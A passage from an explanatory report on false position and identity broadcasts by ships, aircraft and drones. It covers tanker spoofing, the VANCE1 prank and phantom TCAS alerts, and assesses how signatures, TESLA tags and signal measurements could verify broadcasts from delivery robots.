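GPS interference also happens in peacetime. *GNSS Interference Detection and Localization using ADS-B Data* (Liu, Lo and colleagues, 2025) describes an event in Denver in January 2022, when one unauthorised transmitter disrupted GPS for about 33 hours. It affected emergency services, medical communications, rail systems in a neighbouring city, and aircraft within 50 nautical miles of the airport. Any delivery robots in the area that depended on GPS alone could all have lost their positions at the same time, for more than a day.

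Robots could carry better receivers than ships do. According to Humphreys, the receivers on ships are perhaps 15 years out of date, and some use a single frequency from the American satellites, whereas a smartphone can use four satellite systems. A robot could carry a phone-grade chip and check its position against images from its cameras. But better equipment helps only if the rules permit it. Humphreys points out that a ship's crew could navigate with a tablet that has a better chip, but if the ship then had a collision, the insurer would probably refuse to pay because nobody had approved the tablet. Robot operators could face the same problem if the rules certified only one kind of receiver and were never updated.

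### Tankers that lie about where they are

On 5 July 2025, satellite-navigation interference made the tanker Skipper appear to circle at an oil terminal near the Iranian town of Bidkhun for 33 minutes. A few hours later, the ship's operators probably began falsifying its position themselves, according to *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* by SkyTruth, an environmental group that studies satellite images and tracking data.

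During the interference, the positions jumped into a circling pattern that has become common. Afterwards, the ship seemed to follow its own course, but it moved in ways a real tanker does not. Early on 6 July, a radar satellite passed over the position Skipper was broadcasting and detected no ship, although a vessel 333 metres long should have shown up clearly. Another tracking organisation, TankerTrackers.com, told SkyTruth that Skipper was at an oil terminal on Iran's Kharg Island on 8 July.

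After that the ship sailed to the Chinese coast and back to the Gulf, apparently broadcasting its true position. It then went around Africa to South America, where it appeared to drift in Guyana's waters from late October. SkyTruth thinks this track was probably false from 27 October to 8 December. The New York Times published an image that shows Skipper at a Venezuelan oil terminal on 18 November, during that period. The US Coast Guard boarded the ship on 10 December, and American officials said it had falsely claimed Guyana's flag.

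Skipper's operators seem to have lied only when they had something to hide, so months of accurate broadcasts are weak evidence that the next one is true. The July interference would also have given them an excuse, since jamming is frequent in the Gulf and anyone there can blame an odd track on it. It took satellite images to show that jamming did not explain Skipper's later broadcasts.

Global Fishing Watch, which maps fishing and shipping from AIS data, found strong evidence that four tankers broadcast false positions in the Black Sea between January and May 2023, probably to conceal visits to Russian ports. The practice has since grown, at least in some trades. *A new level of spoofed calls in Persian Gulf* (Huesmann 2026), an analysis for the International Union of Marine Insurance, counts more than 900 falsified voyages to the Iraqi port of Khor al Zubair between January 2025 and July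 2026. The tankers appeared to load there while they were somewhere else, most likely collecting sanctioned oil. Traders blend Iranian crude with Iraqi oil and export it with Iraqi papers, so it helps them to show a visit to an Iraqi port.

For over a year, ships reported 45 to 78 false visits a month, about 45 percent of all reported visits. In March 2026, when the war nearly stopped tanker traffic, the number fell to six. Huesmann attributes the drop to the lack of real traffic in which to hide false voyages. This is plausible, but tanker operators who could not load Iranian oil also had less reason to pretend they were loading Iraqi oil. From April the number partly recovered, to 20 to 26 a month, and their share of reported visits rose to 57 percent.

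False visits fell by more than half, but their share of all reported visits rose from 45 to 57 percent because real visits fell by three-quarters. If there were about 60 false visits a month before the war, and they made up 45 percent of the total, there were about 73 real ones. If there were later 23 false visits a month, and they made up 57 percent, there were about 17 real ones. The percentage still matters to insurers because it is the chance that any one reported visit is false.

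### Borrowed identities and how common they are

An operator can also report the right position under the wrong identity. Nobody has published a reliable count of the tankers that use scrapped ships' identity numbers, but there are estimates for fishing boats. The 2025 Global Fishing Watch summary *Tenfold increase in public vessel tracking supports science, management and policy* (Kroodsma, Bantock and colleagues) estimates that about 1 percent of the fishing fleet either falsifies its identity or shares an identity number with other vessels, and that less than 0.01 percent intentionally broadcasts a false position.

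At those rates, a fleet of 100,000 boats would include about 1,000 with a wrong or shared identity and fewer than ten with a deliberately false position. The difference is probably due to effort, since an operator has to falsify an identity number only once but has to keep changing a false position believably. Some shared identities may also result from carelessness, such as an owner programming the same number into several boats.

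Both rates are probably too low, because analysts can count only the falsehoods they detect. The same summary compares AIS data with more than 50 public registries and finds a match for 63.5 percent of registered fishing vessels at least 24 metres long, or about 18,000. The other 10,000 or so may be inactive or may not use AIS, but Kroodsma and colleagues say some could be broadcasting an incorrect identity.

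Deliberate false positions are very rare across the whole fishing fleet, but they are the majority among tankers reporting visits to Khor al Zubair, a port with a profitable smuggling trade. This contrast matters more than the exact numbers. An average for all robots would be just as misleading about the ones that cause trouble. Suppose 1 percent of a city's robots transmitted a borrowed identity, and these were ten times as likely as the others to hit somebody and drive off. In a city with 1,000 robots, those ten would cause 100 such incidents for every 990 caused by the rest, so about 9 percent of the victims (100 out of 1,090) would have the wrong company's identifier on their phones.

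### False tracks on the public map

In the early hours of 28 January 2026, a spoofed track on ADS-B Exchange showed one of the US president's Boeing 747s, under the call sign VANCE1, drawing a cartoon face over President Trump's Florida estate. The face came from a meme about Vice President J.D. Vance, and the drawing took about two hours, according to Know Your Meme's *Air Force One J.D. Vance Meme Spoof*. A second drawing appeared on 29 January, using the identities of both presidential 747s.

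No such flight had taken place. Fan (2026), in *A fake Air Force One seemed to appear over the United States*, reported that somebody had probably fed invented data into the website's network, and that no aircraft were in danger. The best evidence that the data arrived over the internet is in a discussion among programmers and tracking hobbyists, wubin's *Somebody used spoofed ADSB signals to raster the meme of JD Vance*, where commenters reported that the track was missing from five other tracking sites. Many receivers in that part of Florida would have picked up a radio transmission and passed it to more than one site. The track also showed the supposed 747 flying at 80 knots, at heights of up to 50,000 feet.

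A false upload can mislead people looking at a website, but it doesn't put anything on a pilot's display, so VANCE1 was far less dangerous than a false radio signal would have been. However, a commenter reported that during the second drawing, ADS-B Exchange blocked access to the histories of the two addresses involved. That is a sensible way to stop a prank, but it also hides any genuine history those addresses have. An operator with an embarrassing record might benefit from an attack that led an aggregator to take the whole record down.

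Bjorn Bergman, an analyst who worked for both SkyTruth and Global Fishing Watch, found suspicious tracks for nearly 100 naval vessels between August 2020 and July 2021, according to *Warship positions faked including UK aircraft carrier* (2021), a BBC report. One track put an American destroyer four nautical miles inside Russian territorial waters. Bergman compared tracks with satellite images and other data, and proved that those of 15 vessels from seven countries were false.

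Another false track showed a US warship passing through the Kerch Strait, which Russia controls and had closed to foreign warships. Bergman told KENW (2021), a public radio station, that a real passage would almost certainly have led to a major confrontation. Most worryingly, a government could cite one of these tracks as evidence of a provocation that never happened.

It is still unclear who made the false warship tracks or how they got into the databases. Bergman told the BBC that the route into the databases was unknown. According to Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks*, analysts had for years noticed ships in impossible places, including Antarctica and the Utah desert, and had wondered whether the cause was faulty transmitters, misuse by crews or interference by outsiders. In an introduction to Wired's *Phantom Warships Are Courting Chaos in Conflict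 Zones* (2021), an editor at a foundation that campaigns for more resilient navigation thought that no radio transmission had been involved. If so, the warships are the same kind of case as VANCE1, and nearby crews' own equipment would have shown nothing unusual, though the tracks could still have misled anyone relying on the public map.

In 2026, ships with names such as Jersey Devil 404 and Opium Cargo appeared on maps of the Strait of Hormuz, some following erratic and clearly false tracks. Seatrade Maritime's *The rise of AIS ‘trolling’ in the Strait of Hormuz* found no practical motive, such as hiding a voyage, and no credible evidence of who was responsible. Arsenio Longo, founder of the ship-tracking company Huax, said that some were real, traceable ships with provocative text in their name or destination fields, while others probably did not exist.

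These names fooled nobody, but Longo pointed out that somebody still had to check and explain each one when navies and shipping companies had more urgent work. Robot broadcasts that included free text would create the same nuisance, because an insulting name for a robot or its AI would appear on nearby phones. A scheme that transmitted only numbers and took the names from a registry would avoid most of this nuisance.

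### The phantom aircraft at Washington National

A phantom can have physical effects when a machine or its crew must react to it at once. Over about three hours on the morning of 1 March 2025, ten aircraft approaching Washington National Airport received warnings of another aircraft very close to them, and three broke off their landings. One crew told controllers that "there was something diving straight onto us", according to FLYING's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*. Nobody saw such an aircraft, and the controllers had none on radar.

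The warnings came from the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which airliners carry as a last defence in case air traffic control fails. TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates from the replies whether a collision is likely. If it is, TCAS issues an instruction to climb or descend, which the pilots must follow immediately, even if it contradicts a controller. TCAS cannot check that a reply is genuine.

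ADS-B allowed outsiders to investigate the phantom but was not its source. When TCAS gives a command, the aircraft broadcasts a report of it, which in this case included the intruder's apparent altitude, distance and direction. Public receivers had picked up 110 of these reports. *Unknown Target* (Longo, Ratto and colleagues, 2026) combined them with recordings of the pilots' radio calls. Eight of the ten aircraft had received commands, and the other two only warnings.

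The affected aircraft came from two manufacturers and dated from 2004 to 2021, so it is unlikely that they all developed a fault on the same morning. The intruder was always at about the same altitude, usually within a few hundred metres, and seemed to move along with each aircraft in turn. Pilots should have been able to see a real aircraft doing that. Longo and colleagues concluded that a transmitter on the ground was the most likely cause, and that the events were consistent with a deliberate attack.

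They are also consistent with a mistake by officials. In a U.S. House of Representatives (2025) letter dated 14 April, the senior Democrats on the transport and homeland security committees wrote that the FAA had analysed the radio signals and traced the false alerts to counter-drone equipment. The Secret Service had switched it on at a nearby military site, outside the limits it had agreed with the FAA and without telling the agency. The letter reports ten commands, while the reconstruction shows eight aircraft receiving one, perhaps because the letter covers the whole first week of March and includes Coast Guard aircraft.

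Senator Ted Cruz had already given a similar account at a hearing in March, blaming the Secret Service and the Navy for testing counter-drone technology on the frequencies TCAS uses. Cruz asked Chris Rocheleau, acting head of the FAA, whether this was accurate, and Rocheleau replied, "Yes, sir, that is correct", according to FlightGlobal. *Secret Service anti-drone test accidentally sent D.C. flights urgent cockpit alerts* (Funk, 2025) also covered the hearing, which took place two months after a collision near the same airport killed 67 people.

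The Secret Service told FLYING that it "did not conduct any drone system testing" in the Washington area that day. The House letter asks whether the equipment was on for a test or because of a suspected drone, and the Secret Service denied only a test.

The evidence for the counter-drone explanation is much stronger than that for a hostile attack. The explanation is based on the FAA's measurements, and the head of the agency confirmed it to senators. But the measurements are not public, and Longo and colleagues noted that neither the FAA nor the accident investigators had published an explanation.

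Longo and colleagues estimate that the transmitter was about 890 metres from the centre of a restricted area around the vice president's residence. Their slides for a security conference give a 94 percent probability that it was inside this area. In their paper, however, they define the figure as the area's likelihood relative to that of the best-fitting location. It therefore supports only the much weaker claim that the restricted area fits the data nearly as well as the best-fitting location does. They also warn that finding a transmitter does not identify its user, because a hostile state could place one beside a sensitive site to throw suspicion on the government.

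Phantom aircraft can also appear by accident, even in position data from an official source. To help other pilots, the FAA broadcasts the positions of aircraft that its radar detects but that may not have ADS-B. A hobbyist in wubin's thread described a case near New York in which this service apparently transmitted false aircraft, each rotated 13 degrees around the radar from the position of a real one. The likely cause was a mistake in correcting for the difference between magnetic and true north. This account is one person's analysis.

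The Washington case is a good reason not to let identification broadcasts control how robots move. Suppose a city required delivery robots to stop whenever they received a broadcast from an ambulance. A false ambulance broadcast could then stop every robot in range, perhaps on a crossing. A false identifier that only appears on somebody's phone causes confusion and unfair complaints, but it can't stop traffic.

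### Framing an operator or escaping blame

A copied identity is probably the most dangerous kind of false identity for an honest operator. If a robot knocks somebody over while transmitting another company's identifier, the victim's phone records the wrong company, and witnesses may not be able to correct the mistake if both companies use the same model. The accused company can produce its own log showing that its robot was elsewhere, but it would have much stronger evidence if an independent receiver had picked up the same identifier in two places at once.

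A phantom robot is less useful for framing somebody for a particular accident, because nobody will remember seeing it, but it could do more damage to statistics. A competitor with a transmitter could make a rival's robots appear to spend hours longer blocking a wheelchair ramp. Someone in another country could do the same by uploading false data. VANCE1 looked suspicious because other networks had no trace of it, but on a street with only one receiver, there would be no other network to check.

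Interference can make a machine appear to be somewhere it shouldn't be, even when nobody is faking its position. The false position near Bidkhun put Skipper at an Iranian oil terminal, and the same signals would have put an innocent tanker there too. A robot waiting outside a shop could likewise report that it was on a railway line or in a school playground.

Operators who want to escape blame have simpler options, such as borrowing an identity or reporting a false position. Tanker crews have to report positions many kilometres from their true ones, and satellite images can expose them. The operator of a robot blocking a ramp could make it appear to be beside the ramp by shifting its reported position only two metres. Satellite navigation is often wrong by more than that between tall buildings, so it would be very hard to prove that the error was deliberate.

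Once people know that false broadcasts happen, a guilty operator might escape blame without falsifying anything, by claiming that somebody copied its identifier or jammed its receiver. A victim will struggle to disprove this. A fair rule would make the operator support the claim with its own records, since it has far more information about the robot than the victim does.

Broadcasting the name of the AI would give companies something else to lie about. A company could report that a remote worker was steering when its software was, or the reverse, depending on which carried less liability. It could also modify a supplier's model, cause an accident with the modified version and broadcast the original's name, which would falsely implicate the supplier. Bystanders can contradict a false position because they can see where the robot is, but they can't see which model is controlling it. A valid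 signature on the message would not expose the lie either, because the company would hold the registered key.

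## How a broadcast can be checked: signatures and independent measurement

A receiver can check a broadcast with cryptography or with measurement. A digital signature shows that the sender holds a particular secret key. Timing the radio signal shows roughly where the transmitter is, and radar or a camera can show roughly where the machine is. Aircraft and ships broadcast without signatures, and changing that would take many years, but regulators could require signatures from robots from the start.

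### Why aircraft and ships do not sign their messages

ADS-B and AIS are useful because any equipped craft can read messages from craft it has never encountered, without first exchanging keys. Veara, Moy and colleagues (2025) note in *TBRD* that authentication would make such systems more complex and could leave some equipment unable to read messages from the rest. That is a serious drawback in equipment meant mainly to prevent collisions.

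Existing messages also have very little room for a signature. A common signature is 64 bytes (512 bits) long, and an ADS-B message has a 56-bit payload, so one signature would need at least ten extra messages. An aircraft that signed once a second would send more than three times as many messages as it does now. The FAA has already barred most drones from the frequency these messages use, for fear of saturating it. A ship's position report fits in one AIS time slot, and a signature would take about three more.

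A new channel or a shorter code would solve the space problem, but signatures would still require new transmitters and receivers, and every country's registry would have to issue keys that other countries' receivers accept. US aircraft owners had almost ten years to install ADS-B Out, under a rule that covered only one country. Until nearly everyone had changed over, a forger could leave out the signature, because receivers would still have to display unsigned aircraft, most of which would be real.

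Early adopters could still get some protection if a registry recorded which aircraft always sign their messages. Receivers could then flag any unsigned message that used one of those identities. But a forger could use the identity of an aircraft that doesn't sign. Pilots also could not safely ignore a flagged aircraft, since it might be a real one with faulty equipment.

No fleet of pavement robots broadcasts yet, so no existing equipment would need replacing. A government could require signatures from the start, and receivers could then treat every unsigned message as suspect.

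### An identifier derived from a key

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, has designed such a system for drones, called the Drone Remote Identification Protocol (DRIP). The existing Remote ID standard reserves space for authentication but does not fully define a method, and the checking service it describes relies heavily on the observer's internet connection. Wiethuechter, Card and Moskowitz point out in *DRIP Entity Tag (DET) Authentication Formats and Protocols for Broadcast Remote Identification* that an observer who cannot authenticate messages cannot tell whether they come from a drone or from a nearby laptop or phone.

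Under DRIP, each drone has a secret *private key* and a matching *public key* that anyone may have. The drone uses the private key to calculate a signature from a message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, and the check fails if somebody has altered the message.

The drone's identifier comes from its public key. Moskowitz, Card and colleagues, in *DRIP Entity Tag (DET) for Unmanned Aircraft System Remote ID (UAS RID)*, divide its 128 bits as follows:

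| Part | Bits | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 28 | Marks the number as a DRIP identifier |
| Authority | 14 | Names a top-level body, such as a national aviation regulator |
| Registry | 14 | Names a registry under that authority |
| Algorithm | 8 | Shows which signature and hash methods apply |
| Hash | 64 | A fingerprint calculated from the public key and the four parts above |

The identifier takes 16 bytes, so it fits in the 20 bytes that Remote ID allows. Anyone can transmit another drone's identifier, just as they can its serial number, but an impostor can't produce a signature that matches it. An operator also can't edit the registry part to make a drone appear to come from a more reputable registry, because the hash would no longer match.

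A new key means a new identifier. Moskowitz and colleagues recommend against moving a key to another drone, or even to replacement electronics in the same drone. Under the same rule, a robot whose electronics were replaced would get a new identifier, so its registry would also need a permanent number to link the old identifier to the new one.

The hash is only 64 bits long, and participants in a security review on an IETF mailing list warned that a well-equipped attacker could find a different key pair with the same hash. At a trillion attempts a second, this would take about seven months on average. A phone that only compared the key with the identifier would accept the substitute, but one that also checked the registry's endorsement would reject it, because the endorsement contains the full public key.

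### Checking a drone without a connection

Card and colleagues ruled out even a simple cryptographic exchange between drone and phone, because Remote ID has to work over one-way links and often without the internet. A DRIP drone therefore broadcasts everything that a phone needs:

1. **Endorsement:** before the flight, the registry signs a statement that links the drone's identifier to its public key for a limited period.
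2. **Chain:** the authority has signed a similar statement about the registry, and the body at the top of the system has signed one about the authority.
3. **Broadcast:** the drone sends all these statements repeatedly, along with its ordinary messages.
4. **Fresh signature:** the drone signs its current position and time with its own private key.
5. **Verification:** the phone starts from a public key that it already has in storage, checks each statement in turn, and then checks the drone's signature.
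6. **Comparison:** the phone or its owner compares the signed position with what is visible in the sky.

The fresh signature is necessary because anyone can record an endorsement and broadcast it again. A forger could also record a signed position, so each signature has a start time and an end time, which Wiethuechter and colleagues suggest setting about two minutes apart. A recording replayed within that period would still pass the time check, but the signed position would be wrong unless the forger's drone was close to the real one. If the signed position and the sighting disagree too much, DRIP requires the software to reject the data as if the signature had failed.

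The drone has to send a fresh signature at least every five seconds, its own endorsement at least once a minute, and the two higher endorsements at least every five minutes. In Wiethuechter and colleagues' example schedule, a phone with perfect reception gets the complete chain within 136 seconds. A robot blocking a wheelchair ramp would probably stay in range long enough for that, but a drone flying straight overhead at 12 metres a second would be within 300 metres of the phone for only 50 seconds. If the phone had never encountered the drone's registry, it might have to store the messages and finish checking them later.

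Another drawback of working offline is that a phone can't receive cancellations. If someone steals a drone's key and the registry cancels it, the phone will go on accepting the old endorsement until it expires. Endorsements that expire sooner would limit the damage, but operators would have to renew them more often.

Wiethuechter and colleagues recommend nine colour-coded results for the observer's screen instead of a simple pass or fail. Yellow, for example, means that the phone lacks a key it needs, red means that a check has failed, and orange means that some messages under the same identity have passed and others have failed. The distinction between yellow and red would also matter for pavement robots, because a missing key is not evidence of fraud by the operator.

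In 2024, Wiethuechter and colleagues listed Japan as the only country requiring drones to send authentication data, and Japan uses its own scheme. The US rule does not require drones to send this data.

### Fitting a signature into 25-byte messages

The Remote ID standard splits authentication data into pages, each of which fills one 25-byte Bluetooth 4 message. Two bytes of every page go on labels, which leaves 23. The first page loses another six to a header and has room for 17. Three pages therefore hold 17 + 23 + 23 = 63 bytes, one byte too few for a 64-byte signature. **A bare signature takes four messages.**

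DRIP sends a 64-byte signature with a type code (1 byte), start and end times (8 bytes) and the drone's identifier (16 bytes). The total is 89 bytes, which takes five messages, called pages. Over Bluetooth 4, DRIP adds a recovery page, from which the receiving phone can reconstruct any one missing page.

| What the drone sends | Bytes | Messages | With recovery page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare signature | 64 | 4 | 5 |
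| Signature with code, times and identifier | 89 | 5 | 6 |
| The same, with two ordinary messages inside | 139 | 7 | 8 |
| The same, with hashes covering eight ordinary messages | 177 | 8 | 9 |
| Registry's endorsement of the drone | 137 | 7 | 8 |

The version with hashes, which DRIP calls a *manifest*, is the most efficient. The drone sends its ordinary messages, followed by a signed list of their 8-byte hashes. A phone hashes the messages it has received and looks for the results in the list. Each manifest also contains the hash of the previous one, so later removing part of a recording would leave a visible break.

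Under the recommended schedule, a drone sends eight ordinary messages, a nine-page manifest and one page of an endorsement every second. Authentication therefore raises its traffic from 8 messages a second to 18.

On a crowded street, this could defeat its own purpose. With 100 delivery robots in range of a phone, each sending four unsigned messages a second, overlaps already cut the share of packets that get through to 74 percent. A manifest for those four messages takes eight pages, including the recovery page, and the phone needs at least seven of them. The table assumes that the phone already has the robots' public keys:

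| How often each robot signs | Packets per robot per second | Chance that a packet arrives | Chance of reading a given manifest | Chance of reading at least one in a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every second | 13 | 38% | 0.6% | 29% |
| Every five seconds | 5.8 | 65% | 16% | 89% |

Signing a fifth as often makes a phone three times as likely to be able to verify a particular robot within a minute. The calculation is crude, but it supports Wiethuechter and colleagues' advice that a drone staying in one place on a busy channel may do better to authenticate less often.

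Newer radio modes avoid most of this problem. A Bluetooth 5 packet can hold nine messages, so a five-page signature fits alongside four ordinary messages, and the phone receives all of it or nothing. However, the design limits authentication data to 201 bytes in every mode. That is far too small for ML-DSA, a US standard for signatures that should resist quantum computers, because even its shortest signature is 2,420 bytes.

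### Delayed keys: the TESLA method

A less resource-intensive way to authenticate a message is to attach a short tag calculated from the message and a secret key. But a receiver needs the same key to check the tag, and anyone with the key can forge messages. TESLA (Timed Efficient Stream Loss-tolerant Authentication) avoids this problem by revealing each key only after the sender has stopped using it.

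The sender prepares a chain of keys in reverse. It chooses the last key at random, then calculates each earlier key from the one after it with a one-way function *H*:

*K*ᵢ₋₁ = *H*(*K*ᵢ)

Anyone who knows *K*₅ can calculate *K*₄, but nobody can calculate *K*₅ from *K*₄. The sender gives *K*₀, the end of the calculation, to a trusted server before setting off. In the fifth second of the journey, it tags its message with *K*₅, which it keeps secret until the sixth. A receiver can then use *K*₅ to check the tag, and apply *H* to *K*₅ five times to check that the result is *K*₀. If the message arrived before the key was public, only the sender could have made the tag.

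Europe's Galileo satellites authenticate their navigation messages with TESLA and signatures, in a service that became fully operational in July 2025. This makes Galileo's signals harder to imitate, though it cannot prevent jamming. Researchers have also proposed TESLA for ADS-B and AIS, but Veara and colleagues say neither proposal has been widely adopted.

Veara and colleagues built a version for Remote ID, called TBRD, and published it in October 2025. The pilot's phone generates the keys in a protected part of its processor. The phone sends *K*₀ and the flight times to a server and loads the keys for that flight onto the drone. The drone broadcasts its ordinary messages over Wi-Fi once a second, with 68 bytes of authentication data: a 4-byte counter, a 32-byte tag and the previous 32-byte key. Somebody who captures the drone in flight gets only the keys left for that flight, whereas capturing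 a drone that signs its messages might expose a key that is valid for years.

The team compared the two kinds of calculation on an ESP32-S3, a cheap processor common in add-on Remote ID modules:

| | TESLA tag | Digital signature |
|---|---|---|
| Time to calculate | 10 milliseconds | 1.2 seconds |
| Average power | 129 milliwatts | 216 milliwatts |
| Length | 68 bytes, including the key and counter | 139 bytes |

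The signature took longer than a second, so this processor could not have signed every second as the Remote ID standard requires. Based on the times and power figures, each signature used about 200 times as much energy as a tag.

The comparison puts signatures at an unnecessary disadvantage. Veara and colleagues chose a signature with a 512-bit key to make both methods equally hard to break. DRIP's usual signature is 64 bytes long and uses a smaller key. It should be considerably faster, although the team did not time it. In Remote ID pages, TBRD's 68 bytes take four messages. A DRIP signature alone also takes four, and one sent with its times and identifier takes five. TESLA therefore saves little space over DRIP unless the designers shorten the tags and keys. Galileo, for example, uses tags of only 40 bits.

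Veara and colleagues also simulated four drones that used each other's Remote ID positions to avoid collisions while crossing a 40-metre square. When an attacker added five imaginary drones, all four real ones changed course. With TBRD, the real drones ignored ten imaginary ones because the attacker could not register a *K*₀. This is evidence that the checking logic works, but the simulation passed messages over a computer network, so it did not test whether they would get through by radio.

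Because of the delay, a receiver can't distinguish a forged message from a real one for up to a second. That is a long time for preventing collisions but harmless for tracing a robot. The sender's and receiver's clocks must also agree closely. If a busy Wi-Fi channel holds a message back until its key is public, the receiver can no longer trust it, so TBRD transmits only during part of each second. A phone also has to connect to the server to get *K*₀, though it can do this after the flight.

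A bigger weakness for accountability is that TESLA leaves no lasting proof of who wrote a message. Once a key is public, anyone can calculate a valid tag for a message that the robot never sent. If a robot knocked somebody over, its operator could claim that the victim had faked the recording on their phone afterwards. The victim would need independent evidence that the message existed before the robot revealed the key, such as an aggregator's copy with a reliable timestamp. A digital signature doesn't have this problem, because the private key never becomes public. Signatures are therefore better for a scheme meant to settle complaints, at least if its radio channel has room for them.

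### Timing the signal at several receivers

Cryptography cannot show where a transmitter is, but the arrival time of its signal can. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a receiver close to the transmitter gets a message slightly before one further away. For two receivers *i* and *j*:

*c*(*t*ᵢ − *t*ⱼ) = *d*ᵢ − *d*ⱼ

Here *c* is the speed of light, *t* is the arrival time at each receiver and *d* is that receiver's distance from the transmitter. The time of sending cancels out, so the calculation doesn't depend on any clock on board the machine, but the receivers' clocks must be synchronized.

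Suppose two receivers, A and B, stand 900 metres apart on a straight, open road. A drone flying low over the road reports that it is between them, 200 metres from A and 700 metres from B. The message should reach A first, by (700 − 200) ÷ 300 = 1.67 microseconds. Instead, it reaches B first, by 0.33 microseconds, so the transmitter must be about 100 metres closer to B than to A. If it is over the road, it is 500 metres from A and 400 metres from B, and the reported position is wrong by 300 metres.

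Clock errors can't explain this discrepancy. If the two clocks disagreed by 0.1 microseconds, the difference in distance would be off by 30 metres, but the report is off by 600 metres.

Two receivers can show that a reported position is false by comparing when the signal reaches each of them. They cannot locate the transmitter, because the same time difference fits every point on a curve. A third receiver usually gives a position on the ground, and a fourth adds height. Air traffic control and flight-tracking networks already use this method, called *multilateration*, to locate aircraft that do not broadcast a position.

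A forger with one transmitter can't easily defeat multilateration by changing or delaying the message, since any delay affects every receiver equally. The forger would need several transmitters, each heard by only one receiver. But multilateration is much less useful for a robot beside a wheelchair ramp. If the robot moves two metres, the difference in arrival times changes by at most 13 billionths of a second, and a reflection from a wall can easily cause a larger error. The receivers would also need special equipment, because phone apps don't time Bluetooth packets nearly that precisely.

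### Comparing signal strength with distance

Almost any receiver can measure how strong a signal is, and signals get weaker with distance. Dickerson, Guvenc and colleagues (2026), in *RSS-Based Verification of Drone Remote ID Position Claims with Unknown Transmit Power*, use this formula for the received power *r*, in decibels:

*r* = *β* − 10*γ* log₁₀(*d*) + random variation

*β* depends mainly on how powerfully the drone transmits, and *γ* on how quickly the signal fades in those surroundings. A Remote ID message does not include the transmitter's power, so the receivers have to estimate both values from their readings. They then test whether the reported positions produce a pattern of errors too large to be due to chance.

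A single reading gives only a very rough estimate of distance. In the study, *γ* was 2.34 and the typical random variation was 3.4 decibels, enough to make a transmitter seem 40 percent further away than it is. Checking a position therefore takes many readings from several places. Webb and colleagues use at least four receivers to estimate a suspicious drone's actual position and transmitting power together.

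Dickerson and colleagues simulated six receivers in a ring with a radius of 600 metres. A drone flew past at 12 metres a second, reporting a position 200 metres from its true one. Their test detected the false position 67 percent of the time using 20 seconds of messages, with a threshold that produced one false alarm per 1,000 drones reporting their true positions. A slower method that searched for the best-fitting position detected it 70 percent of the time. The team calculated that no test without knowledge of the drone's power and surroundings could exceed 85 percent.

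With one false alarm in every 1,000 tests, a city that tested 1,000 robots every 20 seconds would average three false alarms a minute. A single alarm would therefore be a poor reason for a fine, but the city could use it to decide which robots to inspect.

A false position can be harder to detect when it is farther from the true one. If a drone reports a position very far away, that position is nearly the same distance from all six receivers, and a more powerful transmitter could explain the readings. In one direction, the simulated drone could exaggerate its distance without limit, and no such test would have caught it 90 percent of the time at that false-alarm rate. Some of these reports could be rejected as implausible, because Remote ID has a range of about a kilometre and a drone 50 kilometres away would not be heard. If the drone's transmission power were known, the evidence in the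 worst direction would be nine times as strong. A scheme for robots could easily provide this information by requiring each model to transmit at a fixed, registered power.

The results also depend on the number and position of the receivers. Three receivers could never verify a hovering drone to the required standard. Even six could not verify one near the centre of the ring in any practical time, because it was almost the same distance from all of them. For a given drone, the best ring had a radius about equal to the drone's distance from the centre, and halving or doubling that radius required 4 to 11 times as many messages.

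In these simulations, the random variations are independent and the drone transmits at constant power in all directions. Results would probably be worse on a street. If a robot parks behind a van, the van weakens every message in the same way, so collecting more messages hardly helps. An operator could also deliberately vary the transmission power. The method could not expose a robot that shifted its reported position by two metres, because for a receiver 20 metres away this would change the expected signal strength by about one decibel at most, well within the random variation.

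### Impossible motion, radar and images

A single receiver can detect some false positions by checking whether the machine could have moved as reported. If a pavement robot reports two positions 200 metres apart, 10 seconds apart in time, it would have had to travel at 72 kilometres an hour. More sophisticated software predicts the next position from recent speed and direction, and raises an alarm if the reported position differs from the prediction by more than the expected error. Webb and colleagues' detector similarly tests whether each new signal-strength measurement fits the transmitter's expected location.

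Motion checks are easy to run, even on old recordings. They work well against satellite-navigation interference, which often makes positions jump, and against pranks such as the Boeing 747 shown flying over Florida at 80 knots. They work poorly against an operator who takes some care, because a false track will pass if it follows the pavement at a normal speed or shows the robot standing still.

Radar and images don't depend on the machine's broadcasts. A radar satellite showed empty water at the position the tanker Skipper was broadcasting, and controllers at Washington National had no radar trace of the phantom aircraft. But satellites see a given place only occasionally, and a delivery robot is far too small for most of them to detect. Ground radar is expensive and has difficulty detecting small objects among buildings.

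On a pavement, cameras and people can also check a broadcast. Somebody at the ramp can see that a robot is there and compare the number on its side with the identifier on their phone. A photograph showing the robot, its number and the ramp would settle a dispute about a two-metre difference in position better than any of the radio measurements. It would also help if a broadcast had used another company's identifier, unless someone had copied that company's number onto the robot too.

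### What a successful check leaves open

| Check | What remains uncertain after a pass |
|---|---|
| Registry's endorsement | Whether the sender holds the drone's private key |
| Signature on a current position | Whether the position is true, and who has the key |
| TESLA tag | The same, and whether a recording is genuine once the key is public |
| Arrival times | Which machine the transmitter is attached to |
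| Signal strength | Whether the position is wrong by a small amount, or by a large one in an unlucky direction |
| Plausible motion | Whether somebody invented a realistic track |
| Radar or images | Who operates the machine |

A signature is reliable evidence of which robot sent a message only if no other machine can use that robot's key. An operator could copy one robot's key into ten others, or a thief could take it from a robot left in for repair. Storing the key in a chip that will not release it makes both harder, but an operator could still move the chip to another machine or use it to sign that machine's messages. Wiethuechter and colleagues recognise a version of this problem, noting that even when a signed position matches a drone in the sky, the signer may be an accomplice or someone watching the drone and signing positions to match.

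As Dickerson and colleagues point out, an aircraft with a valid key can sign a false position as easily as a true one. This can happen without any dishonesty. Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)*, say that most small drones rely on GPS alone for tasks such as following a route. If somebody imitates the satellite signals, such a drone will broadcast the wrong position with a valid signature. Arrival times or a camera could expose the error, so it makes sense to check a disputed position against at least one measurement as well as the signature.

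No outside measurement can confirm the name of the AI in a broadcast, and a valid signature shows only that someone with the company's key sent that name. Checking whether the model was actually in control would require evidence from the robot's own hardware.

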